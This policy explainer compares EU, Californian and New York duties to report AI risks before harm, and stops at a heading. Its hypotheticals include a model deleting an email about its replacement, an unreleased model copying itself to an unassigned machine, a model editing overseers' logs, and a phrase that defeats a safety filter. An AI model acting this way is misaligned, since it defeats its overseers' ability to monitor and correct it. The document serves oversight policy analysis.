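# Reporting duties for AI risks that have not yet caused harm

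## Risks that exist before anyone is harmed

Incident reporting means telling an authority about events in which a product or activity hurt someone or might have. Airlines, hospitals and medical device makers all do it, and when the law requires a report, the trigger is usually serious harm, such as a death or an injury. Lawmakers have begun to write similar duties for artificial intelligence (AI). AI poses a problem for rules triggered by harm, because a company may learn from its own tests that its model is dangerous long before the model hurts anyone.

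In the United States, an AI company whose testing turns up alarming behaviour may have no clear obligation to make it public if there is no breach, no effect on investors, no consumer harm and no rule for its sector. In a Reuters explainer from September 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no single federal law aimed at the developers of highly capable systems. They also found no broad duty to disclose dangerous behaviour, alarming new capabilities or deceptive conduct that has not yet caused concrete harm. Most of the general duties they describe apply only after an incident has had consequences. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all fifty states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Federal Trade Commission,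 which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue a company for deceptively concealing known dangers, but this power does not create a duty to report them.

Some reporting duties apply before any harm occurs. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that one of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53 requires only an increased risk of catastrophe.

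### Models, providers and what can go wrong

The models at issue are general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers on EU law, describes them as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. A provider is a company or other body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market, whether for payment or free. American laws use the term "developer" instead.

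EU law adds the idea of systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. The European Commission gives as examples a model that lowers the barriers to making chemical or biological weapons, and an autonomous model that people fail to keep under control. EU lawmakers set a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations) in training to identify the most advanced models. When the Commission wrote, that much computation cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies were building models of that size.

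A capability is something a model can do if someone asks in the right way, such as finding a security flaw in a program. A propensity is something the model tends to do in a given situation, whether or not anyone asked for it, such as covering up a mistake. Providers use safeguards to keep both from causing harm. They train the model to refuse certain requests, screen questions and answers with filters, and limit which computers the model can reach. A model with an alarming capability may still be safe to sell if its propensities are mild and its safeguards work. If the provider then learns that the safeguards do not work, it has evidence of an unrealised risk, meaning one that has not yet caused harm.

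### From hazard to harm

Industrial safety researchers have long divided the development of accidents into stages. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and rail, and then adapted this research to AI, distinguishing four stages. The table below follows a hypothetical model that can write code to sabotage a waterworks' pumps through all four.

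| Stage | Meaning | The invented model | Nearest OECD term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A condition or capability that enables a system to cause harm | Testers discover the capability before release | AI hazard |
| Situation | A hazard in an environment where it could cause harm | The provider releases the model to the public | AI hazard |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not, generally through circumstances beyond the system's control | A user attacks a waterworks whose staff happen to have unplugged the pump controller that morning | AI hazard |
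| Harm event | An event in which the system did cause harm | The next waterworks loses pressure and a hospital runs dry | AI incident |

Wei and Heim call conditions (hazards and situations) "issues" and events (near misses and harm events) "incidents". The distinction matters for reporting because people detect the two in different ways. They notice an incident through harm or near harm, once the system is interacting with the outside world, but will find an issue that has not yet led to either only if they look for it, by testing the model or having experts attack it (red-teaming).

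In *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes events that lead to harm from events that could. An "AI incident" is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; a violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard", in the wording that Wei and Heim reproduce, is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". A "serious AI hazard", according to the trade association techUK's *OECD incident report* (2024), could plausibly lead to a serious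 incident or an AI disaster.

The OECD's "hazard" category thus covers everything short of harm, from a laboratory test result to a narrowly averted disaster. It fits near misses least well, because the danger has usually passed by the time anyone describes one. Wei and Heim classify near misses as incidents and acknowledge that this departs from the OECD's scheme.

Other sources also disagree about what counts as an "incident". The AI Incident Database, a public collection built partly by volunteers, accepts "near harm" as well as harm, while Sidhu and colleagues find that most definitions written for policy, including the EU's "serious incident", are based on harm that has already happened. In one research article that Wei and Heim reviewed, "incident" meant a worrying result in a model test, before any harm had occurred. A law that requires companies to report "AI incidents" therefore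 does little to establish what they must report until its drafters define the word.

### Six kinds of unrealised risk

A regulator can remain unaware of at least six kinds of risk if reporting is required only after harm occurs. These kinds overlap, and the examples are hypothetical.

The clearest example is a dangerous capability found in testing. Suppose a provider's chemists find that an unreleased model can talk an untrained person through making a nerve agent, correcting mistakes along the way. The evidence is in the provider's test records, and perhaps also with an outside laboratory that has signed a confidentiality agreement. A reporting duty triggered by harm would not yet apply, and may not for years, because the capability does no damage until someone with bad intentions uses it. In *Message Incoming*, a Federation of American Scientists memo, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024)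 asked whether an AI laboratory in this position would tell the public, notify the government in confidence, or quietly patch the model before release. They proposed a national reporting hub that would accept hazards as well as incidents. Reporting to the hub would be voluntary, so the laboratory would still decide which of these to do.

Tests can also reveal a harmful propensity. Suppose a model acting as an office assistant in a simulation learns that its operator plans to replace it, and in three of two hundred runs it deletes the email about the replacement. Anyone who saw only one of those runs would probably blame a bug. Only the provider, which has all two hundred transcripts, can see a tendency. Nobody lost anything in the simulation, so no harm-based duty arises. After release, the same conduct may cause losses too small or too scattered for any one of them to require a report. The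 provider also cannot count on a quick fix, because AI safety failures are probabilistic, as Wei and Heim note, and harder to fix in the model itself than an ordinary security flaw.

A provider often learns of a weakness in its safeguards from someone else. For example, a hobbyist discovers a phrase that makes a model stop refusing questions about explosives and writes to the company, which needs six weeks to repair its filter. During those weeks, the evidence is held by the hobbyist, the provider and anyone else who has found the phrase, including people with strong reasons to keep quiet. The weakness causes no harm until someone exploits it, and the damage may then surface months later in a police file that contains nothing to connect it with the model. Wei and Heim distinguish detecting an incident from attributing it to a particular AI system, and a provider would need both before it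 knew that it had a harm to report. A report about a weakness in safeguards is also useful to attackers, which is only partly true of reports about the other kinds of risk, so it matters a good deal who receives it.

Near misses tend to have more witnesses. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) might order ten times the right dose for a hospital pharmacy, and a nurse might send the box back. The hospital may know about the error, and the provider may have a log entry that looks like any other order. Because no patient was harmed, a reporting duty that depends on injury would not apply. A regulator is also unlikely to hear about the error another way. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. Mature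 high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does so for AI.

Some risks arise while a model has no users outside the company. A developer might put an unreleased model in charge of its research computers and discover a month later that the model has copied itself to a machine nobody assigned to it. The company's staff would hold all the evidence, and there would be no customers to complain or victims to sue. Wei and Heim observe that some risks, including self-copying, come with merely possessing a model and can materialise at any point in training or testing. Yet several of the definitions they reviewed only count incidents that occur after deployment. A reporting duty based on one of those definitions would exclude internal use even when it caused harm.

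The evidence may also be so dispersed that no single party holds enough of it to recognise the risk. For example, a dozen firms might run their purchasing agents on the same model. Each firm notices one payment to a supplier that does not exist, and writes off a few hundred euros. Seen together, the twelve payments would suggest a common fault or a common attacker, but a harm-based duty applies to each event separately, and each of these would fall below any sensible threshold. Sidhu and colleagues note that signs of trouble are generally spread across partner companies, cloud providers and application developers, and that no single actor can see them all. Automatic monitoring is only a partial solution. In a study of generative AI cloud services that they cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Pooling such reports is possible but requires extensive reporting infrastructure.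 By one estimate that Wei and Heim quote, American aviation authorities learn of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, using a central reporting system and at least ten others.

### Learning from harm that is rare and very large

Regulators can reasonably wait for harm and learn from it when harm is frequent and each case is small, because they can count the cases, look for causes, and change the rules before the total grows large. The harms that worry people most about general-purpose models are not both frequent and small.

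The OECD's *Name it to tame it* describes risk as depending on the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. A risk can therefore be grave even if the event has never happened. Suppose a model carries a 1% chance each year of a disaster that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, but the probability of ten years without a death is 0.99^10, or about 90%. A regulator who received only reports of harm would most likely receive none in that decade, and the first report would be of the disaster itself.

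Events short of harm happen far more often. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. Their review also cites an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harm event. At that ratio, the imaginary model would produce about thirty near misses over the same ten years, enough for an investigator to start seeing what they have in common.

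It is uncertain how far these figures apply to AI, and Wei and Heim make their argument conditional on AI incidents occurring at similar rates. The analogy seems to fit accidents better than deliberate misuse. Hospital staff see most of the errors around them and want to avoid repeating them, whereas someone who tries and fails to make a weapon with a model's help tells nobody. The most serious kinds of misuse may therefore produce few near misses that anyone could report, and a regulator would have to learn about these risks mainly from what testers find in the model beforehand.

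People who agree that evidence of an AI risk can appear before any harm still disagree about how it should reach a regulator. Some would require reports only after harm occurs, because a statute can define harm and an outsider can check it, and would keep earlier warnings voluntary. Others would require providers to disclose dangerous capabilities and near misses once they know of them. A third group is less willing to rely on what providers choose to look for and would have regulators find the risks through outside testing.

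## What EU law makes providers report before harm

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those with systemic risk, to track, document and report relevant information about "serious incidents" without undue delay (Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, and where appropriate to national authorities. The duty has applied since August 2025. It covers very little risk that has not yet caused harm, because the Act defines a serious incident by the harm that results.

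Article 3(49), in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, applies when an incident with an AI system, or a malfunction of one, leads directly or indirectly to at least one of four results:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights
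- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" allows for a long chain of causes, but the chain must still end in one of these four results. A laboratory test in which a model explains how to grow a dangerous virus has led to none of them. The third result is the broadest, since a company can infringe a fundamental rights obligation without injuring anyone. A model that reveals personal data from its training material might qualify, but the third result does little to bring the risks of weapons or loss of control under the reporting duty.

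The definition also refers to an AI system, while Article 55 regulates models. A chatbot is a system, and the language model inside it may also run in hundreds of other companies' products. A model provider therefore has to link its model to a failure in a product it may not control. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, addresses this link by referring to cases where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events for providers of general-purpose AI*). Incidents during development therefore seem to count, but only once they have caused harm.

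The Act's definition of systemic risk is much wider. Article 3(65) includes risks from the most advanced capabilities that have a significant impact on the EU market because of their "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Such risks can arise at any point in a model's lifecycle, according to *Recital 110* in the online edition of the Act by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. A provider could therefore know of a systemic risk for a year, and be legally required to assess and reduce it, without ever having a serious incident to report. Whether the AI Office learned of the risk in that time would depend on the Act's other duties and on whether the provider had signed a voluntary code.

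### Notification during training

A provider's first duty under Article 52 is to notify the Commission when a model meets the Act's condition for "high-impact capabilities" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). It has at most two weeks from the day the model meets the condition, or from the day it becomes known that the model will. The Act presumes that any model above the 10^25 threshold meets the condition. The Commission is reviewing this threshold, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

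The notification can be due before a model has finished training. Lawmakers reasoned in *Recital 112* (Future of Life Institute) that providers can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold, because they reserve computing resources well in advance. Early notice lets the AI Office anticipate a release and start talking to the provider. The recital treats this as especially important for open-source models, because compliance measures may be harder to apply after release.

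The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which may be little more than a figure for computation. The provider can argue at the same time that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the European Commission discovers an unreported model, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk. It can also designate models on other grounds, including test results, the number of users and access to tools, according to its questions and answers.

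Article 52 is binding, has a fixed deadline, and applies even if no harm has occurred. However, its threshold is an amount of computation, which is only a rough indicator of danger and may become a worse one. The chairs of the group that drafted the EU's code for these models wrote in July 2025 that they had assumed the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. If those estimates are right, notifications will become less useful for identifying which models the AI Office should worry about.

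### Risk assessment and the Code of Practice

The first two points of Article 55 require the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing (red-teaming), and to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks from the model's development, release or use (RGPD, *Article 55*). Both duties cover risks that have not yet caused harm, but neither requires the provider to send its findings to anyone. The AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026 and can ask for information, but it needs a reason to ask first.

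Even a binding duty to test is unusual. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have substantial markets or influence but no frontier developer. It found that none of the other nineteen imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

The duty to send findings comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Its Safety and Security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the member states have confirmed that following it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, though it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Under *Article 55* of the Act, a provider that follows neither an approved code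 nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means of compliance".

### The safety framework

A signatory first sends the AI Office its Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company assesses risks and decides whether they are acceptable. It must formally approve ("confirm") the Framework within four weeks after the Article 52 notification and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days of that approval.

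The Framework normally sets out tiers of risk, which the signatory must define in measurable terms based on a model's capabilities. For example, one tier might begin when a model can give an untrained person substantial help with a biological weapon. The signatory describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when one of its models will first exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The AI Office may therefore receive a forecast of a dangerous capability before any of the signatory's models has it.

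The AI Office does not receive test results at this stage. Signatories commit to running light tests throughout a model's life, at points they define in advance, such as a given amount of training computation, but the Code does not require them to pass on each result as it comes in. A surprising result can oblige the signatory to reassess its Framework, but only if the result gives reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework's adequacy, or the signatory's adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. If the Framework already has a tier for the new capability, the signatory may have nothing to update.

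### The Model Report

The test results arrive in the Model Report. In the text of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the signatory must give the AI Office access to this report by the time it places the model on the market, and may only redact what national security laws require. The report has to contain, among other things:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, and how the signatory obtained them
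- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do
- any available reports by independent external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows
- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold
- a high-level description of how the signatory plans to develop the model over the next six months

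The comparison of risk with and without safeguards is particularly useful because two models may look equally safe to the public when one is incapable of helping with a weapon and the other is capable but has a filter. The Model Report should show the AI Office which model is which and how much safety depends on the filter.

The signatory must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops it from choosing only flattering examples, but five samples can easily miss a rare failure. The office assistant described earlier deleted an email in three of two hundred test runs, and five random runs would include at least one of those three only about 7% of the time. The signatory must also add any particular runs that materially inform the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can request a larger sample. Both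 safeguards work best when somebody already suspects a problem.

The Code sets no waiting period between the Model Report and the release, so the AI Office may receive the report on the day the model is released. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days after that, provided that it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the justification for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but need not contain the detailed test results.

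After release, the signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include new capabilities or propensities, changes in how people use the model, better testing methods that cast doubt on earlier results, and serious incidents or near misses. The signatory should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" and give the AI Office access within five business days of approving it. If a deliberate change to the model calls for an update, the signatory must finish the update before releasing the changed version.

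Signatories must also provide an update at least every six months on their most capable models on the market. This requirement does not apply if a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as its access to tools) have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier model with acceptable risks.

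### Incident reports under Commitment 9

Commitment 9 of the Code turns the Act's "without undue delay" into deadlines, which run from the day the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. A suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" is enough, without proof that the model caused the event. The table compares the events in the Code with those in the Act.

| Event in the Code | Initial report due within | Among the four results in Article 3(49)? |
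|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | No |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | Yes |

Until an incident is resolved, the signatory sends a further report at least every four weeks. It sends a final report, including an analysis of the root cause, within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

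Only the cybersecurity breach could be reportable before any of the Act's listed harms has occurred. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the provider's filters. The Code's glossary definition of a breach covers an unauthorised person, or the model itself, accessing the weights or moving them out of secure storage. On a plain reading, a signatory that discovers a theft has five days to tell the AI Office, even if the thief has not yet used the model.

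A signatory could dispute that reading by arguing that a theft only counts once it has led to, say, serious harm to property. The glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over competing interpretations, and Commitment 9 concerns "serious incidents", which under the Act must lead to one of the four results. But this argument would make the five-day deadline nearly redundant, since most such breaches would also fall under another row of the table. It would also fit poorly with the Code's instruction to interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The plain reading therefore seems better, but it rests on a voluntary code. Article 55 alone would not clearly oblige a provider outside the Code to report a theft that had caused no listed harm.

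Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own. A comparison of EU and Californian law by Gomez and colleagues (2026, cited in Schwab and colleagues) found no duty to report them and no mechanism for combining related incidents that are each too small to report. The Code partly makes up for the missing duty. A near miss can require a new Model Report if it undermines the signatory's justification. A report on a serious incident must also include any connected patterns, such as data on earlier near misses, but the AI Office then learns of them only after the harm. The Code's drafters noted that evidence from before an incident is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten, so signatories have to keep records in advance, though they can keep them internal until there is an incident.

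The Commission has treated these reports separately from reports on high-risk AI systems, such as those for remote biometric identification. Its September 2025 draft guidance on high-risk systems expressly excludes the duty to report incidents involving models with systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a template for reporting those incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The template covers the information in Commitment 9, so it follows the same definition of an incident.

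Providers of high-risk AI systems normally report serious incidents to national authorities under Article 73. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed who receives some of these reports. The amended Article 75 makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of systems built into very large online platforms or search engines (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If such a system is high-risk, its provider reports serious incidents to the AI Office, which must promptly inform the relevant national authority.

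This change could help the AI Office notice that failures in several of a company's products come from the same model. It will probably make little difference for some time, because the main rules on high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The Omnibus did not amend Articles 52 or 55 or the definition of a serious incident, so the change does not add any duty to report before harm.

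### One model's first fourteen months

The following timeline applies these rules to an invented model called Marram. Its provider has signed the Code, has never built a model of this size, and uses all the time the rules allow.

| Date | What happens | What the AI Office knows |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The provider commits to a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations | Nothing |
| 25 January | The provider notifies the Commission | A model above the threshold is on its way |
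| 1 March | The provider sends its Framework, which it approved on 22 February | The company's risk tiers, planned safeguards and forecasts |
| 10 May | A routine test shows that the half-trained model can guide a novice through most of the steps of growing a dangerous virus | Nothing new |
| 1 September | The provider releases Marram with a filter for such questions, and sends the Model Report | The test results, and the case for relying on the filter |
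| 18 October | A hobbyist shows the provider a phrase that defeats the filter | Nothing new |
| 6 December | The provider sends an updated Model Report, which it approved on 29 November | The filter failed, and the provider has replaced it |
| 10 January 2028 | The provider discovers that an intruder has copied the weights | Nothing new |
| 15 January | The provider reports the theft | Someone else can run Marram without the filter |
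| 6 March | The provider learns that Marram helped a poisoner to kill a man | Nothing new |
| 16 March | The provider reports the death | The victim, the harm and the chain of events |

Although the provider meets every deadline, the AI Office learns of the virus result sixteen weeks after the provider does. During those weeks the model is not on the market, so the public is not exposed to it through ordinary use, but employees can use it and a thief could steal the weights. The AI Office also cannot comment on the filter before the release unless the provider chooses to consult it.

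### Models that stay inside the company

Suppose the provider had been so alarmed in May that it decided not to release Marram and used it only for its own research. The Model Report would never have been due, because its deadline is the day the model goes on the market. The more dangerous a model appears, the more likely its provider is to keep it off the market and so never have to submit the report.

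It is unclear whether the Act applies to such a model at all. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, finds a similar exclusion in Article 2(8) and concludes that the Act only regulates models placed on the EU market. However, Recital 97, which the European Commission cites in its questions and answers, exempts certain models that a company uses purely for internal processes, but not models with systemic risk. This could mean that models with systemic risk are always covered, or the recital could apply only to models that would otherwise be subject to the Act, which an unreleased research model might not be. The duty to notify during training shows that at least one obligation can begin before release, but not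 which others do.

The Code gives the AI Office partial information about how companies use models internally. Signatories recognise that they should manage risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release, and their Frameworks must take account of models they are developing or using. A Model Report on a released model must describe the model's use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models, and outline how the company's more advanced models may differ from its current ones. The outline need not include test results for the more advanced models.

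Commitment 9 also covers a model's whole lifecycle, so a provider could have to report within five days if an unreleased model copied its own weights out of secure storage. This again assumes that a breach counts as a serious incident even if it causes none of the four harms. The provider would not have to make such a report if the model showed the same ability in a test but its weights stayed in secure storage.

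### Providers outside the Code

If Marram's provider had not signed, the only reports in the timeline with a clear basis in the Act itself would be the notification in January 2027 and the report of the death in March 2028. The provider would have to report the death without undue delay, but would have no deadline in days. In the fourteen months between the two reports, it would still have to test the model, assess its risks and reduce them.

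A non-signatory would also have to show the Commission that its methods were adequate. It might well hand over some of the information that signatories put in a Model Report, particularly if the Commission insisted. But Article 55 does not say what that demonstration must contain or when it is due, and does not require a provider to report again when it discovers something new. A non-signatory could therefore comply in good faith and still release Marram without the AI Office knowing about the virus result.

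### Discoveries between updates

Signatories' reporting duties are least certain after release. When the hobbyist defeats Marram's filter, the provider has to decide whether this materially undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. In this case, the provider should conclude that it does, because those reasons rested on the filter. A provider with several overlapping safeguards could reasonably conclude otherwise, and would then owe no immediate update.

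The conditions that the provider wrote into its first Model Report limit its discretion over when to report. If it stated that its justification would fail once outsiders could reliably defeat the filter, the AI Office can hold it to that statement when they do. A provider that described those conditions vaguely has more room to delay reporting.

The six-monthly update may not close the gap either. A provider can skip it if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, and a broken filter does not change the first two. The Code lists vulnerability to the removal of guardrails under "model affordances and other systemic risk sources", without specifying which of the two it is. If it counts as an affordance, the AI Office could learn of the weakness at the next six-monthly update; otherwise, it might not learn of it until someone exploits it.

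## What American and other rules make developers report before harm

No US federal statute requires developers to give a regulator anything like the EU's Model Report. The binding American rules on the most capable models come from two states, California and New York, which define a reportable incident in almost the same words. Both definitions include only one kind of event that has hurt nobody. Each state also requires developers to provide some information about risk in other documents, which go further than EU law in one respect, a model's use inside the company.

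### California's four critical safety incidents

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Any company that has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

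Every frontier developer must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk
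- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

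The first three kinds of incident under SB 53 require harm, so a developer that discovers a theft of its weights does not have to report the theft under that law until it results in death or injury. A signatory of the EU Code would have five days to report the same theft, on the plain reading of Commitment 9.

The fourth kind does not require harm, but it is narrow. Suppose a model maintaining a developer's software edits the activity log that its overseers read. The developer would have to report this only if the edit was deceptive, served to subvert monitoring, and showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely. At least at first, the developer itself decides whether the edit meets that last condition.

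The exception for evaluations is also narrow, since it covers only those designed to elicit this behaviour. The developer may still have to report the model for editing the log during a test of its programming skill. If the model deceives its overseers in a test set up to find out whether it will, the result is exempt, however worrying it is.

California's legislators wrote in the act's findings that timely reporting would help the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. But the emergence of a capability is not one of the four kinds of incident that developers must report. A developer has no critical safety incident to report if its tests show that a model can guide a novice through growing a virus, if its filter fails, or if it avoids a disaster by luck.

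Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This shorter deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. So if a developer learned that would-be poisoners had a stolen copy of its model, it would seem not to have to report this under SB 53 until someone was harmed, even if the danger was imminent.

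The two systems would treat the invented model Marram very differently. Its provider made several reports to the AI Office, but at 3 × 10^25 operations Marram would be too small for SB 53 to cover. If its developer had used five times as much computation, SB 53 would apply, but the virus result, the defeat of the filter and the theft of the weights would still not require incident reports. The poisoner's killing of one man might also not require a report. It would count as the first kind of incident if he had used the stolen copy. Otherwise the state would have to argue that one death was harm from the "materialisation" of a risk that the law defines by more than 50 casualties.

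### Internal use and published reports

SB 53 goes further on models that stay inside the company. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the Office in writing. The duty applies even if a model has caused no harm and has not been released. If Marram's developer had been large enough and had kept the model for its own research, it would have had to send California these summaries, but it would never have had to send the EU a Model Report.

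What the summaries contain depends on what the developer has assessed. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. But each company designs its own assessments, and SB 53 sets no minimum contents for the summary. The summaries also cover only risk from internal use, so a developer could reasonably report that a model poses little such risk because only forty trusted employees can use it, even if releasing the same model to the public would be very dangerous.

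For released models, California relies mainly on publication. A large frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to others. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The public can therefore learn of a dangerous capability found in testing before it harms anyone.

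The developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the redacted text for five years, but SB 53 does not require it to send that text to the state. A responsible developer would remove details of how a model helps with a virus before publishing the report, and no Californian official would automatically see them. The AI Office, by contrast, receives Model Reports almost unredacted.

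The state keeps incident reports and internal-use summaries confidential and exempts them from its public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. Only the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers and can reach $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but they face no civil penalty under the act if they don't.

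### How New York narrowed its definition

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. She signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced almost all of the original text.

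The first version, available as AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), would have made developers report many more risks before they caused harm. Its definition of a "safety incident" included four kinds of event besides actual critical harm: a model doing something a user did not request; the theft, escape or accidental release of its weights; the critical failure of a technical or administrative control; and unauthorised use. These events did not have to hurt anyone, but they had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by specified means.

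The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts California's four kinds of critical safety incident. The table shows what changed.

| | Version passed in June 2025 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Failure of safeguards | Reportable on the same condition, if the failure is critical | Not listed |
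| A model acting without instructions | Reportable on the same condition | Reportable if it is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, or deception that meets California's test |
| Dangerous capability found in testing | Not listed | Not listed |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

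The first version would probably have required a developer to tell the state when a hobbyist found a phrase that reliably got past its filter for questions about weapons. Under the final version, the developer can repair the filter without telling anyone. Neither version treats a capability alone as an incident, so even the broader first version would not have required an incident report on the virus result, leaving it to other documents.

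Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that the amendment brought New York closer to California but left differences that may affect companies, including the reporting deadline. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or, if earlier, when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer with good grounds for suspicion therefore cannot wait until its investigation ends to report. For the same event, New York could receive a report twelve days before California does.

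New York also requires quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. A developer that wants a different schedule needs the agreement of the office in the state's Department of Financial Services that administers the act, whereas in California it only has to give notice. The New York office can also make rules, and may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to ask for some of the information that the legislature dropped, such as reports on failed safeguards, but a developer would probably object that the legislature had considered and removed that duty.

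### The federal order of 2023

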